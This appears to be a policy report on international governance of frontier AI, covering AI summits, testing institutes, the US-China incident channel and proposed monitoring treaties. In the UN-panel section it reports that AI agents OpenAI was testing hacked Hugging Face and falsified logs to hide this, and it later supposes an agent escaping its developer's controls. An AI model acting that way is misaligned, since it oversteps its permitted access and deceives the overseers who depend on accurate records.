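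States can also write compliance into domestic law. If national laws required companies to register their chips and admit inspectors, a new government that wanted to stop complying would have to repeal those laws or openly ignore them. Companies that had already paid to comply might oppose repeal if it would let less careful competitors into the market.

The inspectorate's funding needs separate protection, because a legislature can keep a country in the treaty and still refuse to pay. A fee on each new AI chip would provide income that does not depend on annual budgets, and very few manufacturers would have to collect the fee. But most of the fees would come from Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, and any government could order companies on its territory to stop paying.

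Members could instead pay in advance. Suppose an inspectorate cost €400 million a year and its founders deposited a reserve of €800 million, enough for two years. If the United States and China together owed 45 per cent of the budget, as they do at the IAEA, and both stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose €180 million a year. The reserve would cover the gap for almost four and a half years, slightly longer than an American presidential term.

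## What governments have agreed on frontier AI so far

No AI arrangement employs inspectors, so none has yet needed a reserve of this kind. Since 2023 governments have signed summit declarations, linked their testing institutes and set up a scientific panel at the UN, and the United States and China have promised to warn each other of serious incidents. All of it is voluntary. The record is short, but it shows whether governments keep taking part and stick to the work they first agreed to do.

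### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

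In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks by the same summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

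That next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds, and several of the companies had not published their frameworks. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

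By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the main subjects had become economic benefits and access for poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | Main subject of the text |
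|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risks |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Risk thresholds and testing |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes | Inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access and economic benefits |

The summits have done well at getting governments to sign their declarations. Each of the three governments that refused to sign a declaration signed the next one. Refusing had few consequences for them, because every summit produces a new declaration and there is no membership to give up.

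The subject of the summits changed much more than the attendance did. The plan for thresholds was the closest the governments came to a promise with a deadline and a result that outsiders could check, and it lapsed without any state having to withdraw from anything. This was partly because each host government chose its own agenda, and France and India had wider interests than Britain. But no other government insisted on finishing the work on thresholds either.

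### The testing institutes

The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to share research and work towards common ways of testing models. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same model to see whether their methods agree. They started with chatbots in different languages and later tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

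The network cannot require anyone to provide access to a model, and developers give the national institutes access voluntarily. China is not a member, and the institutes do not check one another's governments.

The two leading members soon changed their institutes' names and some of their aims. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose duties include defending American companies against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. All ten original members remained.

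This is a better record than the grain embargo's, which a new American president ended within three months. The British and American institutes have both outlived the governments that founded them. They may have lasted because their work is useful whatever a government thinks about regulation. A minister who wants strict limits and one who wants none can both use a reliable test of whether a model helps people build weapons. The members have never had to agree on what should happen to a model that fails.

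### The UN panel and the September call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals and assess the evidence on civilian AI, but it can't inspect data centres. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Its conclusions don't bind states.

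American support weakened quickly. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The opposing votes did little practical damage, because governments do not send the experts and cannot recall them.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September (*UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Aguirre runs. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done.

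On the day of the brief, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal by political leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The list stayed open, so the figure of more than 30 countries in *Look to the Skies* presumably includes later additions. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. Some of the same governments had planned to have proposals for thresholds ready nineteen months earlier.

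The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The original list of supporters did not include the United States, China or any of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India). France's absence probably does not reflect indifference, since Aguirre names President Emmanuel Macron among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week. President Trump, who also spoke there, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

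The number of governments that signed matters less than which ones did not. Most signatories have few or no frontier developers to restrain, so they could ask for verification without giving up much.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments with the most frontier AI to restrain, have mostly dealt with each other directly. Officials from the Biden administration and China held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

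The Trump administration and China began talks on AI again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held a "first" dialogue on AI, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The dialogue took place during their eighth round of trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led both.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and made the arrangement official. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) sets up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") on risks and benefits. It schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and promises a channel for incidents. Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation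 and competition* (2026).

Neither side promised to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share it. That is at least twice the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025. A president who believes the lead is that long will think his country has more to lose from restraint and less need for it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, sees a similar obstacle in China, because it is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may already be near the most the relationship allows.

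### What the incident channel still lacks

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, because governments can only pass on warnings they have received. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff.

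Experts have suggested where to set that level. Triolo expects the trigger to include an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A lower level would give the two sides more practice using the channel, but each would have to tell a rival about its own developers' failures more often.

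Some in China want firmer terms. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, argues that the two countries should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what should happen if either fails to report one. Such an agreement would come closer to enforcement than any AI arrangement so far. It would be difficult to apply because neither country can currently tell whether the other has reported everything. An agent that attacks a foreign network may leave traces there, but one that escapes its developer's controls inside a Chinese or American laboratory might leave no traces abroad.

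Triolo thinks the channel could be useful during a crisis, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A report detailed enough to help the other side defend itself might also reveal what a secret model can do. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections therefore arises even when the governments only exchange messages.

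### Whether the November exchange took place

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, and were preparing for it within the trade talks. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin ran an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri with a photo caption that still described the dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the officials met.

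Even a postponement might not have broken the promise. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the White House fact sheet to mean the presidents' own meeting in November, which took place and covered AI. In the Taiwanese account, the officials had agreed only to meet again between October and December. The grain exporters' 1980 pledge was similarly loose.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI together and keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also favoured cooperation, but the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

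Bessent described the most concrete result. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Taken literally, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes it, and the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems.

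What the promise requires is also unclear. An officer might approve a whole campaign once, or every strike within it, and both would count as human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because the evidence would be inside military command systems that neither side would open to the other.

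### What each government wants from international rules

At the APEC summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two statements are compatible if he accepts national rules, or a bargain between two leaders, and objects only to rules made by an international body. His government's actions fit that reading, since it voted against the UN panel and set up a dialogue with China a few months later.

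China publicly argues for the opposite arrangement. Its foreign ministry called its AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. When a reporter asked in November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", China News Service reported. But China has also been adding bilateral arrangements, including a November agreement with Australia to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, as 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports.

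China has so far given up little by supporting the UN, and none of these statements includes an offer to admit inspectors. Global rules would restrain the leading country most, and Trump gives this as the reason for China's interest in them.

The Group of 20 (G20) has meanwhile moved towards the American position. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles a few weeks before the Washington summit. The principles favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. Later that month, leaders or ministers of G20 members Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye signed the call to explore a new international institution. The principles seem to be mainly about domestic regulators, so they don't flatly contradict the call, but a government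 that signs both has not committed itself to much.

G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Florida, where Trump and Xi also plan to meet. As of 5 December, the summit has not yet taken place. Sky News Arabia reports that it is scheduled for 14 and 15 December.

### Whether light agreements lead to heavier ones

Few governments have left any of these arrangements, and most that lost enthusiasm for one have stayed in others. This is not evidence that states would stay in a monitoring regime, because none of the arrangements has obliged a government to stop a training run, admit an inspector or give up a chip. They have almost no depth, in the sense that Downs and his co-authors use the term.

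On one view, the surviving agreements have lasted because they impose no obligations. Governments dropped the Seoul ministers' thresholds, which would eventually have defined when developers should stop, but the institutes' joint testing, which places no duty on anyone, continued. On this view, the incident channel will probably last as long as it remains vague, and run into trouble the first time a government has to report something embarrassing.

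Others see light agreements as preparation. McGuire has doubts about the results but thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The analyst Wang Zichen, quoted by CBS News, reads the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability between the two countries less dependent on their leaders. The ozone agreements offer a precedent, because governments first promised to study the problem and accepted cuts two years later. Some of the preparation would also be directly useful to an inspectorate. If the incident channel led both countries to require reports from their developers, each government would collect, for the first time, some of the information that members of a monitoring regime would have to declare.

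If the second view is right, the duties should become more demanding over time. Those agreed at the summits have become less demanding since Seoul. The institutes now run harder tests but have gained no new authority. The US-China track is the most promising of the three because both governments have agreed in principle to share information they might prefer to hide, though they have not yet settled which information.

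It is also very vulnerable to disputes over other subjects. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying that the new rules violated understandings between the two presidents. It did not immediately carry out the threat, and on 24 November it extended a pause in its export controls on several critical minerals.

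The AI dialogue does not cover chips, so the chip rules broke no promise made in it. But officials run the dialogue through the trade talks. The trade truce behind those talks expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop even though neither government had any complaint about them.

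## Proposals for multi-state monitoring, and whether members would stay

So little depends on the AI dialogue between the US and China that either country could end it over a dispute about chips. Researchers outside government have proposed much more extensive arrangements, which would be harder both to start and to abandon. Some proposals would put AI developers under international supervision. Others would have states build AI together, or prepare agreements for governments to adopt after a disaster.

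### What the plans would restrict

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest proposal, and its restrictions could last for decades. It would limit new training runs and cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released many of these models openly, and nobody could recall those.

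The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track many of the people capable of this work, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster above the size limit into declared facilities. After that, they would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

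*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting frontier development continue under supervision. Governments would first regulate their own developers. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would then harmonise the national rules and check that each government applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology, by helping members acquire skills and computing power. Belfield starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which American rules then required developers to report training runs. He expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a few projects at the frontier.

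His threshold is a hundred times higher than the treaty's upper limit and would probably rise, whereas Scher and colleagues would have to lower theirs if training methods kept improving. A rising threshold affects few companies, which limits domestic opposition. But it would not stop other states from acquiring capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that falls between these two. Developers could exceed a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of safety institutes could pause the project if the risk was unacceptable.

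Governments that agreed to have a threshold would still have most of the bargaining ahead of them, because existing proposals differ widely on where to put it. The earlier treaty plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. One, by Tolga Bilge, adds a third at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above which nobody could develop models.

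### Who would decide, and what would follow a breach

Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council of the United States and China would supervise a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and check training runs. The council would appoint the body's director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

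The two governments would also control much of the training in every other member state. Medium-sized runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company that wanted to train a model smaller than DeepSeek-R1 could therefore need permission from both the United States and China.

Members could request a surprise inspection of any suspected site. Once the council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The treaty would allow at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. If inspectors knew only that one of 200 buildings contained a forbidden cluster, 20 visits would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, so they would need good intelligence about where to look.

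The council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The same rule appears to let either of them block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Continuous monitoring at declared data centres, which would not need a vote each time, would partly compensate for this. Both governments would also gather their own intelligence and receive all the technical body's information.

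A member with credible evidence of a serious breach could take any measure allowed against a state that left the treaty, up to military force, and the council would review its action afterwards. If the United States or China broke the treaty, punishment would therefore depend mainly on what the other country was willing to do alone. The treaty would give that country better evidence and an agreed justification for acting, but little collective support.

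Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would let members sell advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that broke the rules would keep its existing chips but could not buy the next generation, and Belfield expects old chips to become uncompetitive within months or years. The state could regain access by complying again. Governments would probably use this penalty more readily than an attack on a data centre, because they could reverse it.

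The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would depend on safety institutes that could halt a project. The existing network of institutes has no such power and does not include China. Members would also have to agree on who bears the burden of proof, a question on which Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe.

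Requiring auditors to prove danger or developers to prove safety could drive members out. A government could contest every pause if the burden fell on auditors. If it fell on developers, a pause might last for years, because evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to the UK's institute. A government whose developers had waited that long would have a ready excuse to leave.

### Pooling the means to build AI

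*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would develop frontier AI but not monitor anyone. It is for countries that have researchers and computing power but could not keep up with the leaders alone. At the time, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A country that relies on American or Chinese systems could lose access to them in a dispute, while one that avoids them may fall behind.

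Members would share a few core facilities and contribute money, chips, data or staff. They might also license the resulting models among themselves. Precedents include the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract many of them.

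This partnership would give its members a strong reason to stay, because a state that left would lose access to future models that it could not afford to build. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. If ten members shared this equally, each would pay about $2.1 billion, and one departure would add roughly $230 million to each remaining member's share. But a departing state would keep its researchers, who would remember many of the trade secrets on which frontier AI depends.

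Partners who worked in the same buildings would learn a great deal about one another's research without inspectors, but nothing about American or Chinese projects. The partnership would also give a future monitoring regime one more frontier developer to inspect. It could still help bring about such a regime, because the United States and China would have more reason to negotiate with countries that could build frontier AI themselves.

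Belfield also proposes a joint project, but one led by the United States with its allies and private companies. It would bring the largest training runs together at secure sites, where governments could watch them more easily. Members would depend heavily on the United States, which Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid.

A more ambitious design would include both the United States and China. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power at a few secure sites and coordinate development there. Governments would be able to stop any project that exceeded agreed limits, with measures ranging from jointly held off-switches to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. The design builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them and therefore has less to gain by racing.

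Leaving would be difficult for a state whose chips were in another country. If the chips were on its own soil, it could seize the site, and the other members would have to decide whether to attack. False alarms would also be far more dangerous than under an ordinary inspection regime. In the earlier example of ten compliant members, a 1 per cent error rate gave a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year. No government could accept that rate if its partners might respond with sabotage.

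### Agreements written before a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible at present. They think a disaster could briefly change this, and want governments to have treaty texts ready. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone agreements to a group of refrigerant gases. Because an American-led draft had already existed for years, governments could act quickly once they were ready to accept it.

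An AI treaty prepared in advance would set out its scope and main obligations but consist of separate parts, so governments could choose the ones that fit the crisis. Governments would also agree on red lines, and crossing one would start a set procedure. For instance, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, governments would have to report the threat. Safety institutes, most of which now only advise and do research, would receive formal duties in an emergency.

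Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, governments trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks, but COVID-19 produced few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats.

An AI disaster could easily fail the first two conditions, because a model built in one country may do damage in another. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the main results within a few months were a non-binding appeal and plans for an incident channel. The hack was small compared with a financial crash, so it is only weak evidence of what a larger incident would lead to.

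Drafting in advance would be most valuable if negotiators used the time before an emergency to settle how members would vote, pay and leave, since those terms matter most once the alarm fades. But Wilkinson and colleagues suggest postponing the hardest questions, including enforcement and how to share the burden, until governments approve the treaty and bring it into force. Governments would then settle them during an emergency, under pressure to accept whatever was quickest.

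Some agreements for a crisis would be much narrower. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two sets of recommendations published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different levels of autonomy.

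As reported, neither proposal involves inspectors, so each country would have to trust the other's account of how its systems worked. Both governments could accept such rules without slowing their developers, so the rules would be easier to keep but less useful for controlling frontier AI. The hotline might still prevent a malfunction from starting a war while governments negotiated something stronger.

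### What would keep members in

The five main designs give members different reasons to stay:

| Plan | What a member gains by staying | What it sees of others | If the leading state wants out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Supervised use of AI chips, and restraint by rivals | The US and China see everything the technical body learns; others see less | It can block decisions without leaving, and must give up its large clusters if it leaves |
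| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Each new generation of chips | Whether the agency finds them compliant | The agency loses much of its power to punish |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | The same audits for rival developers | Whatever audit results the institutes share | Its developers probably escape the audits |
| Joint development (Abecassis and colleagues) | Models it could not afford alone | Its partners' research | The US is not a member, but could restrict the chips the project needs |
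| Pooled computing with deterrence | Access to shared computing, and a say in what it is used for | Work at the shared sites | Others can switch off or sabotage its projects |

Most of these plans rely on access to computing to keep members from leaving, an incentive that is weakest for the United States. Under Belfield's plan, its departure would also do the most damage. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are essential to the supply chain, so they could in principle keep the agreement going without the United States. But Belfield attributes their support for the present export controls partly to their alliances with Washington. If the United States left, they might well follow, as the less committed states did in the six-state example.

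Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could do nearly as much damage by withholding money as by leaving. Executive Council members would pay the whole regular budget, so at first these two governments would be the only contributors. If they split the budget equally, either could halt half of the technical body's work by withholding its share, which would make the body even more exposed to late payment than the IAEA. Charging every member would reduce this risk, but other governments might then ask for a vote on how the body was run.

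Smaller members would have other grievances. They would open their data centres and accept limits on research, but the two leading states would decide what information to share with them. They might stay to keep their chips, but they would have little reason to defend the treaty if one of the leading states began to undermine it.

### States that stay outside

Even a regime that kept all its members could fail because of a state that never joined. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, raises this objection in a follow-up essay. It argues that if only the more cautious countries stop, the first country to build dangerous AI may be one that takes few precautions.

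How serious this is depends on how much safer the cautious countries would have been. Suppose a cautious developer in the lead has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless one behind it has a 40 per cent chance, and whichever finishes first shuts the other out. If the cautious developer stops, the chance of catastrophe becomes 40 per cent times the chance that the coalition fails to stop the reckless one. Stopping is then safer only if the coalition succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. If the cautious developer's own risk were 30 per cent, stopping would be safer with any success rate above 25 per cent.

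MIRI expects AI far beyond human ability to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods, so in its view almost any chance of stopping outsiders justifies a halt. A government that trusts its own developers would want much better odds before giving up its lead. This disagreement about technical risk probably matters more to the dispute than any detail of treaty design.

Outsiders could also weaken the members' commitment without building anything catastrophic. Their companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, and those competitors would press their governments to leave. Researchers could move abroad, and members could hide forbidden work in countries without inspectors. MIRI also warns that members might abandon the treaty and race too if an outsider seemed close to success and they doubted they could stop it.

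MIRI's main reply is that most outsiders would lack the chips. The coalition would deny them new ones, and their existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, but inspectors would monitor those data centres. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outside, forbid their citizens to help foreign projects, and threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to evade the rules. Poorer countries that joined would receive technical help and pay less of the cost.

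These measures could work well against a country with few chips. MIRI concedes that countries with very many chips have to take part. Belfield thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. His plan would therefore start without its most capable rival. The plan would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting inspections, an option that Belfield says the export controls of the time did not offer.

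Taiwan presents a different problem because its disputed status would make formal membership very difficult. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, and would need to because its chip records would otherwise omit the factories where most chips are fabricated.

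### Whether the leading states would join

Wilkinson and colleagues see no reason for the United States to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. They also think that China cannot accept rules giving outsiders access to its confidential models and training methods. Scher and colleagues agree that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and that governments can meanwhile begin with less demanding measures, such as sharing information.

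The Chinese objection is partly technical, so verification methods that keep models hidden from inspectors could weaken it. The American objection is harder to meet because it is to the restraint itself. President Trump's refusal in September to slow down suggests that the American objection still stands, although a different president or a serious accident could change it.

Starting without the leading states would avoid the delay but leave little to monitor. Belfield's plan would cover more if the United States joined, and the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would have its members' own frontier project to monitor. Neither plan would give members information about what was happening in Chinese laboratories.

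### Who would hold the power

Opponents can also argue that a permanent body with authority over AI would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty. It would concentrate AI chips in fewer places, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which could help an authoritarian government. It is also meant to make chips easier to disable, and officials might disable them for reasons unrelated to safety.

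They reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company would probably build the most powerful systems, and perhaps one to ten people would control them. They also suggest giving officials narrowly defined powers, sharing control among several governments and publishing more about how the body works. The director-general's limited term and the 30-day rule for emergency changes would help restrain the technical body.

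This reply is a reasonable case against leaving AI to a few companies. It does not answer governments that object to being ruled by the United States and China. The vetoes restrain the technical body, but nobody outside the council could overrule the two governments that hold them.

Belfield's plan would be gentler but would still divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. He expects critics to call this unfair, as they do with the NPT, and mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent it. The agency could reduce the resentment by applying the same published standard to every country, including the United States. American companies might then fail to meet the standard, and the US government would be well placed to ignore the result.

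### How long it would take

Formal organisations are slow to build. Belfield says the institutions he proposes could take "years or decades". The IAEA opened in 1957 and, by his count, took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given capability may keep falling by a factor of three each year. This is the rate assumed earlier, and it matches an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After thirteen years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than a day. The trend cannot be relied on for that long, but even a much shorter delay would make the agency's task harder.

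Belfield proposes saving time by building on existing institutions in stages. National institutes would first test models, then work together through their network. Governments would then agree on safety standards at the AI summits. After that, an agency would check compliance using published documents and remote measurements, and only later try out inspections of data centres. Governments have largely completed the first two stages, but the third, agreeing on standards, stalled when they dropped their plan for risk thresholds.

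A body that takes years to create could still act quickly once it existed. Under the draft treaty, a government suspected of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days to explain under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors start work in person before engineers finish better monitoring equipment.

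Wilkinson and colleagues think that forums that need consensus would be too slow to manage an emergency. They propose that existing bodies prepare procedures they could use without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Using existing bodies would be quicker than founding an agency, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

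Governments could also start collecting the information that a later inspectorate would need. Belfield thinks a basic chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC is Taiwanese and the other five are American, so the United States could set up most of the register with one partner. The register would miss many chips made in China and others sold before it began. It would still give a future agency a list of places to inspect first, and it would help enforce export controls even if governments never agreed on a treaty.
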